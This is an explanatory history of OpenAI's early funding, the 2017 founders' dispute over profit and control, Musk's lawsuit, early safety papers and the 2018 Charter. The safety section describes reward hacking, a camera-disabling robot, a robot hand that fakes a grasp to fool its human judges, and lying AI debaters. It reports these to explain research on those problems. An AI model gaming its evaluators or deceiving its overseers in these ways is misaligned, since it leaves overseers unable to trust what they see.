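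Altman testified in 2026 that OpenAI had been running "on a shoestring". According to *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026), OpenAI aimed to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million. The major donors included Amazon Web Services, the video-game executive Gabe Newell, foundations run by Moskovitz and by the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and Alameda Research, the trading firm of Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud. According to a note in Siviq's data, $20 million of the nearly $50 million was a 2017 pledge that the donor paid in 2018, so OpenAI's audited accounts put its 2018 revenue at only $30 million.

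Almost all the money in the first year probably came from the two co-chairs. The return for 2016, which Siviq also reproduces, includes a gift of $3,784,637 that OpenAI valued as a "loan balance". Altman had lent it $3.75 million, and the difference is exactly the interest that OpenAI recorded for the year, so he evidently turned the loan and its interest into a donation. The exemption application mentioned a $10 million loan from him, but perhaps OpenAI never drew the rest. The year's other contributions total exactly $10 million, which matches a sum that YC.org, a charity connected with Y Combinator, passed to OpenAI after receiving $10 million from Musk's foundation.

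### Why OpenAI could not easily collect the rest

American courts mainly enforce promises made in exchange for something, and a donor's pledge is a promise of a gift. A charity can sometimes collect anyway, usually by showing that it relied on the pledge, for instance by signing a lease, and some courts are more lenient with charities. But the charity still needs a definite promise from a particular person, and the launch post gave only a combined total for nine funders, with no individual amounts or dates.

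Musk's private offer to cover whatever others did not provide was more specific, but it had no deadline, and the amount depended on what everyone else gave. He also made it in an email to Brockman 16 days before the corporation existed.

The board would also have had to decide to sue, and two of its members, Musk and Altman, were among the nine funders. Charities are reluctant to sue donors in any case, because doing so can discourage other donors.

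OpenAI's tax returns show no pledges owed to it at the end of 2016, but this is only weak evidence that its own accountants did not take the $1 billion seriously. OpenAI counted pledges for tax purposes only when donors paid, so the $20 million pledge from 2017 does not appear as money owed on that year's return either.

Musk was also informal about his donations. Bloomberg's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he acknowledged under questioning that no contract set their terms. He had relied on his understanding of the mission and on reading the corporate charter. "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," he testified. The bylaws gave OpenAI "complete control and discretion" over contributions unless the board resolved otherwise, so a donor who wanted conditions needed to get them in writing.

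### Musk's $38 million

Musk gave about $38 million, 3.8% of the announced $1 billion and, if all of it appears in the returns, 29% of what OpenAI received up to 2021. According to the judge's order, he gave $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and paid $12.7 million in rent for office space between September 2016 and September 2020. The remaining $25 million or so equals five quarterly gifts.

Musk's last quarterly gift came in May 2017. Lopatto (2026), reporting from the trial, quoted an email in which Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, explained that the next payment had been ready. Musk had then told Brockman and Sutskever that funding was paused until they agreed on "the right path moving forward". But he kept paying OpenAI's rent, and just under $10 million of his total came after he left the board.

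Musk gave little of this money directly to OpenAI. Before OpenAI had its tax exemption, it told him to give through YC.org, its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that accepts tax-deductible gifts for a project without its own exemption and passes them on. YC.org kept funding OpenAI after the exemption was granted, and Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, lists a $16.0 million grant for 2017.

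Musk later gave through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity, which are accounts inside a charity from which the donor recommends grants. The donor gets the tax deduction immediately, but the charity owns the money and can in principle refuse a recommendation. Neither side in the lawsuit found a case in which YC.org or a fund had failed to pass on Musk's money, but OpenAI argued that using these intermediaries had ended any legal interest he had in the money.

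The indirect route also helped OpenAI qualify as a public charity. When the IRS measures public support, it counts one person's gifts only up to 2% of the charity's total, but it generally counts a grant from another public charity in full. On its 2016 return, OpenAI claimed $10,275,694 of public support, which is the $10 million plus 2% of the year's total, so Musk's money apparently counted in full because it had passed through YC.org.

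Because donations passed through intermediaries and the IRS withholds donors' names, larger figures could circulate in the press. In 2023 Musk himself claimed to have given about $100 million. That May, *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in OpenAI* (2023), from the news site TechCrunch, compared this claim with his newer figure of $50 million. It subtracted other donors' known gifts from OpenAI's total receipts and found that Musk could have given at most about $57 million. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt pressed him on the amount at trial, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Musk replied that his reputation and the name "OpenAI" had value too, but accepted that he had given $38 million in money.

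### Salaries, computing and the Microsoft deal

OpenAI had 52 employees in 2016 and spent $7.1 million on them, 63% of its budget, according to Siviq's data. Musk and Altman took no pay. Sutskever received $1.9 million, including a $1 million bonus, and Ian Goodfellow, a researcher recruited from Google, received $808,243. In a February 2016 email, Brockman had put Goodfellow's package at Google at $765,000 a year, mostly in stock. The founders' early drafts had warned recruits that pay would be low, and for many it was, but OpenAI matched the market for the people it most wanted. Musk encouraged this, writing that "whatever it takes to bring on ace talent is fine by me". The bar on private gain allows high salaries if they are reasonable, and rival offers of this size are decent evidence that OpenAI's salaries were.

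Cloud computing cost another $2.3 million. On 16 September 2016, two weeks after OpenAI applied for its exemption, Altman sent Musk draft terms under which Microsoft would sell OpenAI $60 million of computing over three years for $10 million. In return, OpenAI would evaluate several Microsoft products, "evangelize" them to researchers and developers, and promote Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, as its preferred provider. The two would announce the partnership together at a Microsoft conference.

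Musk answered half an hour later that the terms made him "feel nauseous". He was willing to let Microsoft donate spare computing time and to let people know about it, but he wanted no contract and no evangelising, so that either side could leave at any time. His version would have protected OpenAI's independence better, but the researchers would have depended on computing that Microsoft could withdraw without notice. The judge's order records that Microsoft supplied discounted computing and OpenAI named it as a sponsor. This arrangement was closer to a sponsorship than to either proposal. OpenAI was a customer with a very large discount, so the arrangement was not the kind of joint venture it had told the IRS it did not plan.

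By 2018 OpenAI had 113 employees, but staff costs made up only 30% of its spending. Of the rest, Siviq's breakdown lists about $5.3 million in costs such as rent and legal fees, and leaves about $30.8 million unlabelled. Most of the unlabelled spending was probably on computing, which would make the computing bill about 13 times what it was in 2016. The founders had already concluded in 2017 that they would need far more computing.

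## The 2017 dispute over profit and control

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI could not yet build AI because it lacked key ideas. He wrote that top people produce those ideas and that large computer clusters "play a less important role". By the summer of 2017 he thought large clusters mattered much more, and they cost more than the founders expected donors to give. The founders negotiated for more than two months over creating a for-profit company but could not agree on who would control it. Musk left five months later.

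### Why donations looked too small

Sutskever explained his new view in an update on 12 June 2017, which OpenAI later published. A large cluster had once let a laboratory run more experiments but not bigger ones, so a university group could keep up with Google. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of processors on a single experiment and make it about 100 times larger. He estimated that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that the minimum cluster size needed to compete had grown 10 to 100 times. Musk replied the next morning that they should find the cheapest way "to ensure compute power is not a constraint".

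On 12 July Sutskever said OpenAI needed to increase its stock of graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had about 100,000. He also wanted OpenAI to grow from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020 and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras, a plan in tension with the launch post's promise of free collaboration. Spending on hardware would have to rise exponentially, but he believed that "AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

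OpenAI could have afforded the first step. Sutskever estimated that the 5,000 processors would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year, which Musk's usual $5 million a quarter would have covered. But $10 billion was ten times the sum in the launch post and about 200 times what donors gave in 2018. The case for a for-profit therefore depended on a long-range forecast, and some of Sutskever's other forecasts in the same email were poor, such as that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. He was right that the field would need enormous sums, though, and investors have since put several times $10 billion into OpenAI.

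OpenAI (2025) asked the court to rule without a trial and wrote that by 2017 it "had become clear" that donations alone could not raise enough money. It was less clear to the founders whether donations could raise smaller sums. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions.

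### From July to September

Brockman met Musk on 13 July to discuss a merger with Cerebras, and they ended up talking about OpenAI's structure. That night Brockman texted Shivon Zilis, a Musk employee who acted as his liaison with OpenAI. Brockman wrote that Musk had said the nonprofit was the right structure early on but "may not be the right one now", and that he and Sutskever agreed. This account of Musk's words is secondhand, but Brockman is unlikely to have made it up, since he gave it to Musk's own liaison the same day.

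On 21 July Musk forwarded an article about China's plans to lead the world in AI, calling it "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman replied by proposing that OpenAI remain a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit in AI research and hardware in 2018, and at some point become a government project. He put only question marks for the date of the last step.

On 11 August OpenAI's software beat leading professionals at the one-on-one version of Dota 2, a competitive video game. Musk wrote that night that it was time "to make the next step for OpenAI" and called the win "the triggering event."

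The founders then had to decide how to divide up the proposed company. On 28 August Zilis sent Musk a summary of what Brockman and Sutskever wanted. Their one non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI, with a guarantee that power would spread after the first two or three years. They would accept Musk having more control if he gave the company more of his time, but not if he gave it less. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that Zilis should encourage them to go and start a company.

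Musk kept negotiating, and in messages on 4 September, Brockman and Zilis discussed his demand for between 50% and 60% of the equity, on which he "sounded fairly non-negotiable". Altman testified in 2026 that an early figure was 90%, DW reported. The lower range has better support, since Altman was recalling a conversation from nearly nine years earlier. According to OpenAI, Musk said on one call that he did not care about equity personally but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars.

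During the September call in which Musk asked how to move to something "essentially philanthropic", Sutskever mentioned keeping the nonprofit alongside an ordinary corporation. Sutskever disliked this idea because the corporation would not be "beholden" to the mission, and he preferred a new company that would be. Musk agreed, adding that the nonprofit "should still exist in some form". OpenAI overstated the similarity when it wrote in 2026 that this was "the exact structure OpenAI has today". In the published notes, nobody on the call proposed that the nonprofit control the company or own any of it.

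On 15 September Musk's wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. The registration is the strongest evidence that Musk accepted a for-profit, because it is a dated official record that does not depend on anyone's memory or notes.

The published messages contain nothing about what this company would pay the nonprofit for its research. As directors of a charity, Musk and Altman owed it their loyalty, but they were bargaining over personal shares in a business that would presumably take over its work.

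### What Musk's board proposal let him block

Musk emailed Sutskever his terms for the board in the early hours of 13 September. Ordinary shareholders would elect three directors, who in practice would be Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. The first round of investors, in which Musk would hold a "supermajority", would appoint four. New lead investors and independent directors would bring the board to 12 members, or more likely 16 if it "really ends up deciding the fate of the world". All but one of the existing directors would have to agree to add or remove any director.

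Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". On a 16-member board he would have a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. The table assumes that he filled all four of his seats and that ordinary decisions needed a simple majority, which his email did not specify.

| Directors | Musk's seats | Votes for an ordinary decision | Votes to add or remove a director | What Musk's four could do alone |
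|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 6 | Pass or block ordinary decisions, and block changes to the board |
| 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 | Block ordinary decisions and changes to the board |
| 12 | 4 | 7 | 11 | Block changes to the board |
| 16 | 4 | 9 | 15 | Block changes to the board |

Any two directors could block a change in the board's membership, and Musk would appoint four of its seven members. He would lose his majority if an eighth director joined, but nobody could join without support from his appointees, so he could keep the board at seven, and keep control, for as long as he liked. The other three founders could also block new directors, but this would help them much less, because they would be in the minority on a board of seven. Even on a board of 16, where the other directors could easily outvote him on ordinary business, they could not remove his appointees without his side's consent.

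Musk expected none of this to matter because, in his experience, boards of good, smart people almost never fight over a single vote. According to Bloomberg, he told the jury in 2026 that he had intended his majority stake to shrink quickly as more investors joined. That may well have been his intention, but his email included no date or event that would force him to give up control.

Altman's testimony fits the written terms. In Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), he said Musk claimed to want control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so. When the co-founders asked what would happen to this control if Musk died, Altman recalled, Musk said maybe he should pass it to his children. Brockman testified that in another confrontation that year, Musk stormed out after they refused him absolute control. "I actually thought he was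 going to hit me," Brockman told the jury, as quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Musk ‘was going to hit me,’ OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026). Altman and Brockman were both defendants, so their accounts are weaker evidence than Musk's own email.

### The letter of 20 September

Musk ended his email about the board by saying he had "a really good feeling about this". A week later, Sutskever and Brockman sent him and Altman a letter with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they had been about to make their final commitment when they realised they had made a mistake.

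They still wanted to work with Musk and offered to give up equity and personal control and to make themselves easy to fire. But his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he did not want that, yet he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the role. They wrote that because they and Musk all feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, they should not set up a company that would let Musk become a dictator.

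This argument holds even if Musk had good intentions. Sutskever and Brockman worried that he would change his mind as the company got closer to AGI, and they wanted a structure that would still work if he did. Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because once the company was close to AGI, it would matter more than any individual and their leaving would not stop it. The same reasoning would count against giving anyone else that much control.

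They had doubts about Altman too. They credited him with being a "genuine counterbalance" to Musk and with holding firm on long-term control when they had been ready to ignore the issue. But they could not fully trust his judgement or understand why he, too, wanted the title of chief executive so much. "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" they asked. "How does it connect to your political goals?" Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* notes that these suspicions go back to 2017, six years before Sutskever voted to remove him.

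The two men admitted in the letter that the prospect of making money within two or three years had led them to nearly say yes to Musk. They had thought their equity was good enough and so had not pushed back on control. But in his private notes from that month, Brockman treated money as a reason to say no. He wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" and thought that accepting Musk's terms would ruin both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". He could have cared about both making money and preventing an AGI dictatorship, but he told Musk only part of his reasoning.

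Neither man objected to a for-profit as such. They ended by hoping that honesty would strengthen "the company that we'll create".

### Musk's ultimatum and the assurances

Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw". He told them to either do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise he would be a fool paying for their start-up. He then added that he was not asking them to accept his earlier terms, which were no longer on offer. He had already paused his quarterly donations. At trial, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, accused him of using promises of money to bully the other founders, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

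Altman answered the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" On 22 September Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to continue with the nonprofit, and knew they would have to guarantee they would not leave to do something else. That afternoon she reported that Altman was "great with keeping non-profit". Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and was taking ten days away to decide how much he wanted to work with them.

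Zilis reported that the plan for a for-profit had "irked" Holden Karnofsky, who had joined the board with Open Philanthropy's grant. He had possibly offered more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, about twice what OpenAI raised in all of 2018, but Karnofsky had not firmly committed to anything.

In the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Gonzalez Rogers described these September messages as reassurances on which Musk might have relied. They are fairly weak reassurances, because the three men described what they currently wanted and did not promise to keep the nonprofit structure for any length of time.

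Musk seems to have noticed the difference, because he asked for more. According to OpenAI, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever in early October that Musk wanted them to "commit" to the nonprofit. Musk would get two more board seats, and they would agree not to quit for some period or recruit colleagues away. They never accepted these terms. If OpenAI's account is accurate, Musk knew he had asked for a binding commitment and had not received one. OpenAI also says Zilis told them a for-profit with Musk was still possible, but not for another six to nine months.

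### Brockman's notes of November 2017

By 6 November Brockman and Sutskever were deciding what to tell Musk. Sutskever had "some pref" for a B-corp (their name for a public benefit corporation) but thought he could be happy in a nonprofit. After breakfast together they concluded that "we truly want the b-corp". Brockman ranked a B-corp under a suitable control structure first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and quitting to do their own thing last.

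Musk's lawyers put the most emphasis on a passage in which Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". If they formed a B-corp three months later, he wrote, "then it was a lie". The judge thought a jury could read this as evidence that Brockman meant to deceive Musk. A more natural reading is that Brockman was refusing to give an assurance that might prove false. He planned to tell Musk instead that they had concerns and wanted "to see the fundraising landscape".

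They did roughly that. According to Brockman's record, they told Musk that they wanted to get more results in the nonprofit and raise money there. This may have been true, but they didn't tell him that they would have preferred a for-profit without him. Brockman knew this was a serious omission and predicted that Musk could correctly complain that they had not been honest about "still wanting to do the for profit just without him".

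Altman and Brockman gave their reassurances in September, more than six weeks before Brockman wrote these notes. The notes are good evidence of what Brockman kept from Musk in November, but only indirect evidence of what he had meant in September. They are weaker still as evidence about Altman, who did not write them. According to Brockman's record of the discussion, Altman wanted Musk to stay on the board and hoped to avoid a "war".

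At the November meeting, Musk was pessimistic about donations. He said he had not expected to provide 70% of the cash and complained that people listed on OpenAI's website had given nothing. He predicted that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw $10 billion. But he encouraged Brockman and Sutskever to try, and offered to take a lesser title if that helped them bring someone in. Brockman thought OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that, for the moment, more money would not make it move faster.

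Brockman came away thinking that converting the non-profit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt" and that it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit from him". Musk's side quoted this as a confession, though Brockman was describing something he and his colleagues had not done and that he thought they should not do. A few days later, however, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that maybe they should "flip to a for profit". This suggests that his scruples did not settle the matter for long. OpenAI left the later entry out of its 2026 post defending the notes.

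They also considered removing Musk from the board. Brockman wrote, "The true answer is that we want him out," but Sutskever felt that they "morally should not be kicking elon out", and they did not remove him.

### The Tesla proposal and Musk's departure

OpenAI says that a few weeks after the talks collapsed, Musk called the failure of the for-profit a happy accident because he thought it could never have raised enough money. He proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla instead, with an immediate budget of $1 billion that would then grow exponentially. In November, Brockman wrote in his notes that "we prefer the non-profit to tesla".

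He and Sutskever had already given a good reason in their September letter, when they worried that Musk would buy Cerebras through Tesla. Tesla had a duty to maximise returns for its shareholders, which did not match OpenAI's mission. The objection is stronger if Tesla takes over OpenAI itself, whereas a public benefit corporation can at least weigh its mission against profit.

According to OpenAI, Musk had already asked in early 2017 for a team to help fix Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Sutskever, Brockman, Karpathy and Scott Gray spent significant time on it, and Musk then hired Karpathy for Tesla. At trial, Bloomberg reported, Savitt also showed jurors an email in which Musk told an executive at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that he had no problem with pitching jobs to OpenAI's staff. Musk answered that people should be free to work where they want. That is a fair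 point about the employees, but Musk was a director of the charity that was losing them. Using the charity's staff to fix Autopilot also raises a question of private gain, unless Tesla paid a fair price for their work.

In January 2018 the founders considered an initial coin offering, the sale of a new cryptocurrency to the public. OpenAI says Musk at first supported using one to raise $10 billion through a for-profit subsidiary. Altman told him on 21 January that some of the safety team had "a lot of concerns". Ten days later Musk rejected the idea because he thought OpenAI would lose its credibility. He also wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that he would cut his involvement to almost nothing unless things changed.

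Brockman replied that evening, reporting some appetite for donations but a "very large appetite for investments", and said that Altman was working on another way to raise money. Later in the email he wrote that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit", because the moral high ground was its biggest tool. Musk's lawyers could fairly cite that line as reassurance, though Brockman promised only to try and also told Musk that investors were interested.

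Karpathy, by then at Tesla, gave Musk a fuller argument that day, writing that OpenAI was "burning cash" and could not fund itself on Google's scale. If it kept publishing its research, Google could copy the advances for free. Becoming a for-profit would attract investment, but building a product would distract from research, and investors might push OpenAI in the wrong direction. He thought the most promising option was to "attach to Tesla as its cash cow" and use money from self-driving cars to pay for AI research. The phrase was Karpathy's, although the judge's order attributes it to Musk. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman on 1 February, calling Karpathy "exactly right" and Tesla the only path with any hope of competing with Google.

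They did not want to work at Tesla. On 20 February Musk held a farewell meeting with OpenAI's staff. By OpenAI's account, he told them to pursue the path they saw to raising billions of dollars a year and said he would work on advanced AI at Tesla. He agreed to keep donating and advising.

But he had not formally resigned. On 25 March Zilis reminded him that he was "still technically on the board" and needed to send Altman a one-line resignation backdated to 20 February. In the same email she told him that Altman was designing an investment with returns capped at 50 times the amount invested. Musk therefore had a description of the idea behind the 2019 company about a year before OpenAI announced it. That December, he put OpenAI's chance of mattering against Google at "0%. Not 1%" and said it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

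### Misled, or refused control?

Musk testified that he thought he had started a nonprofit and that the others stole it, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he argued, on safety grounds, that people building AGI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns". But he also told the jury that he did not oppose for-profit AI companies, only turning a nonprofit into one. He said the co-founders had gone back on what they had agreed and wanted as many shares as possible for themselves.

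The ultimatum, the replies to it and Brockman's notes all support Musk's account of what happened after 20 September. He asked for a nonprofit, and the others told him they were happy with one, though at least two of them still wanted something else. It is less certain whether he believed them. He testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled", but he kept paying OpenAI's rent until 2020.

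OpenAI argues that Musk wanted a for-profit and left when he could not run it. Savitt told the jury that "Mr. Musk didn't get his way", and that there was no record of any promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever. The July texts, Musk's board terms, the company he registered and his endorsement of the Tesla plan make it very hard to deny that he wanted a for-profit. But OpenAI's account of why he left is too simple, because he stayed for five months after the talks failed and his last emails before leaving were mostly about money and Google.

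Both accounts can be largely true. Musk wanted a for-profit in the summer, but that did not entitle the others to mislead him in the autumn. A jury rejected his suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Even fully answering Musk's complaints would not settle whether the founders had treated the charity fairly.

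## Early safety research and the 2018 Charter

In the week after OpenAI's launch, Karpathy said that its researchers were not actively working on AI safety. By early 2017 it employed two people who worked on safety: Dario Amodei, who had come from Google, and Paul Christiano, who had come from the University of California, Berkeley. Both helped write the three papers, released between June 2016 and May 2018, that best represent OpenAI's early safety work.

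The safety team was small, but its exact size is hard to establish because OpenAI's tax returns do not count safety researchers separately. The 2018 paper had three authors, all at OpenAI, but this is only a minimum, since other safety researchers may have been working on other projects. By January 2018 the team had enough influence that Altman warned Musk about its concerns over selling a cryptocurrency.

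### A list of problems

OpenAI's first notable contribution to safety research was a small part in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper by Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues. The paper was mostly the work of Google, the company OpenAI had set out to beat. John Schulman was the only author at OpenAI when it came out.

The paper is about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design. The authors use an imaginary cleaning robot to explain five kinds of problem:

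- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because its goal mentions only dirt.
- **Reward hacking:** it earns a reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own camera.
- **Scalable oversight:** its owner cannot check every decision, such as whether to throw away a sweet wrapper or a stray phone, so it has to learn from limited supervision.
- **Safe exploration:** it should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in a power socket.
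- **Distributional shift:** habits it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested approaches and small experiments for these problems, often along with objections, but did not solve any of them. For example, if a designer penalised a robot for changing its surroundings, the robot might try to stop people from changing them too. The paper was useful mainly because it turned a rather speculative worry about future AI into problems that ordinary machine-learning researchers could test on existing systems.

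### Learning from human choices

In June 2017 OpenAI's safety researchers published a paper with DeepMind, the rival that OpenAI's founders feared. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues, is about how to tell a machine what you want. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score. A programmer normally writes the scoring rule, which is easy for a video game but hard for a backflip, even though people can recognise a good one.

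The researchers replaced the formula with a person's choices. A simulated robot began by moving more or less at random. A person watched two clips of it, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A separate neural network, the reward predictor, then learned to score the robot's movements to match the person's choices. The robot trained on those scores while the person compared new clips, so the robot and the predictor improved together.

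The predictor allows for people being inconsistent. If R(A) and R(B) are the total scores it gives to clips A and B, it expects the person to prefer A with probability

exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an option's chance to about 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the person's actual choices as probable as possible.

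The method needed few comparisons, and people judged less than 1% of what the programs did. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as giving the program the true score. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons and up to about five hours of human time, and on some games the program fell well short of ordinary training.

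The method is only as good as the person's judgement, though. OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

OpenAI later used a version of this technique to train ChatGPT. The technique makes a model more useful to customers as well as better behaved, so OpenAI's safety research is hard to separate from its commercial work.

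### Debate

The robot hand fooled people even though they understood its task. Supervising a system whose work people cannot follow would be much harder. *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei, proposes a way to do it. A person asks a question, and two AIs each give an answer, then take turns making short statements. The person decides which AI gave more true and useful information, and the AIs are trained to win.

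"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a person asking two AIs where to go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller then only has to decide whether the passport would arrive in time, rather than compare every possible destination.

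The debate approach depends on lies being harder to tell than to expose. "AI Safety via Debate" supports it with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge who can do only fairly quick calculations can check one adviser's answers to problems in a class called NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With two perfectly skilled debaters, the same judge can settle problems in PSPACE, a class that most researchers believe is much larger and that includes working out who wins certain board games. Real AIs are not perfectly skilled and real judges make mistakes, so the result is an analogy and doesn't guarantee that debate would work in practice.

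In the paper's main experiment, the judge was a program that tried to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the six. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. These results are encouraging, but the liar could only point to real pixels, whereas an AI arguing in words can invent evidence.

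### What the Charter commits OpenAI to

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, a month before the debate paper and about seven weeks after Musk's farewell meeting. OpenAI said it had refined the Charter's strategy over two years, with feedback from people inside and outside the organisation. The Charter opens with OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve that outcome.

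The campaigners at Not For Private Gain emphasize this second route. They cite Brockman's remark that OpenAI's goal was not to be the ones to build AGI. On their reading, building AGI is only one way to serve the mission, and OpenAI could in principle serve it by letting someone else build it first.

The Charter defines AGI by ability, as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A system could be very dangerous long before it could do most people's jobs, and it is unclear whether the Charter's promises about AGI would cover it. OpenAI has kept using the definition, including in its letter to California's attorney general (OpenAI, 2025). What counts as AGI has also mattered commercially because, according to the programmer Willison (2026), Microsoft for years stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, a provision that appeared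 to end in April 2026.

Four sets of principles follow the mission.

Under the Charter's principle of **broadly distributed benefits**, OpenAI commits to using any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoiding uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It also states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Not For Private Gain quotes a similar remark Altman made in 2017. He said OpenAI was a nonprofit because it never wanted to make decisions to benefit shareholders.

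The Charter is vaguer about money than Altman was, and it does not contain the word "nonprofit". In it, OpenAI expected to need "substantial resources" and promised to "minimize conflicts of interest" among employees and stakeholders, which is weaker than promising to avoid them. OpenAI probably had investors in mind when it wrote this passage, because Altman was already designing an investment with capped returns. An outside reader in April 2018 could not have known that.

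Under the Charter's "Long-term safety" principle, OpenAI commits to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to encouraging other AI developers to adopt that research. The three papers fit this commitment well, since OpenAI published all of them and wrote two with researchers at rival laboratories. But the Charter sets aside no share of staff, money or computing for safety, so it would be hard to prove that OpenAI had done too little.

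**Technical leadership.** OpenAI says it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

Under the Charter's "cooperative orientation" principle, OpenAI promises to cooperate with other research and policy institutions and to provide public goods that help society prepare for AGI, though it expects to publish less of its research over time.

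### The promise to stop competing

The safety principles also address OpenAI's worry that the last stage of AGI development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. Critics call this the stop-and-assist clause.

The reasoning behind the clause is sensible. Two laboratories that are nearly level both have a reason to skip tests that would take a few weeks. If the one behind drops out and lends its staff and computers to the leader, the leader has time to be careful. The clause would also require OpenAI to give up a great deal, so critics see it as a serious test of whether the mission comes first.

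The trigger is loosely defined. OpenAI wrote that it would work out specifics case by case, but that a typical condition "might be" a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Nobody can measure such a chance, and the people best placed to estimate it work at the rival laboratory, which has good reasons to keep its results secret.

The Charter does not name anyone to decide whether the condition is met. By default, the decision falls to OpenAI's own leaders and board, who would have to declare that a competitor was both ahead of them and trustworthy. It leaves other important questions open too:

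- Whose values does the other project have to share, and how careful does it have to be?
- Does "stop competing" mean ending the training of new models, withdrawing products, or both?
- Does "assisting" mean lending staff, handing over computers or merging?
- Who would control the resulting AGI?

The other project would also have to accept the help, and an agreement between two large companies to stop competing could raise antitrust problems.

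Even with all of this settled, the clause would apply only when OpenAI was behind, so it would not require OpenAI to slow down if it believed it was in the lead. The clause also works best with two competitors, because if OpenAI withdrew to help one laboratory, several others could keep racing. OpenAI has accepted that the field now has many competitors. In a May 2025 announcement quoted in Not For Private Gain (2025), it justified dropping its profit caps by saying that they made little sense "in a world of many great AGI companies".

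### Whether OpenAI has used or withdrawn it

OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. It came closest to joining forces with a safety-minded rival in November 2023, after its board fired Altman. Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* reports Sutskever's testimony that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about a possible merger. The deal might have put Dario Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, in charge of OpenAI. But the talks arose from a leadership crisis, not from a finding that Anthropic was about to build AGI, so they are a poor example of how the clause would be applied.

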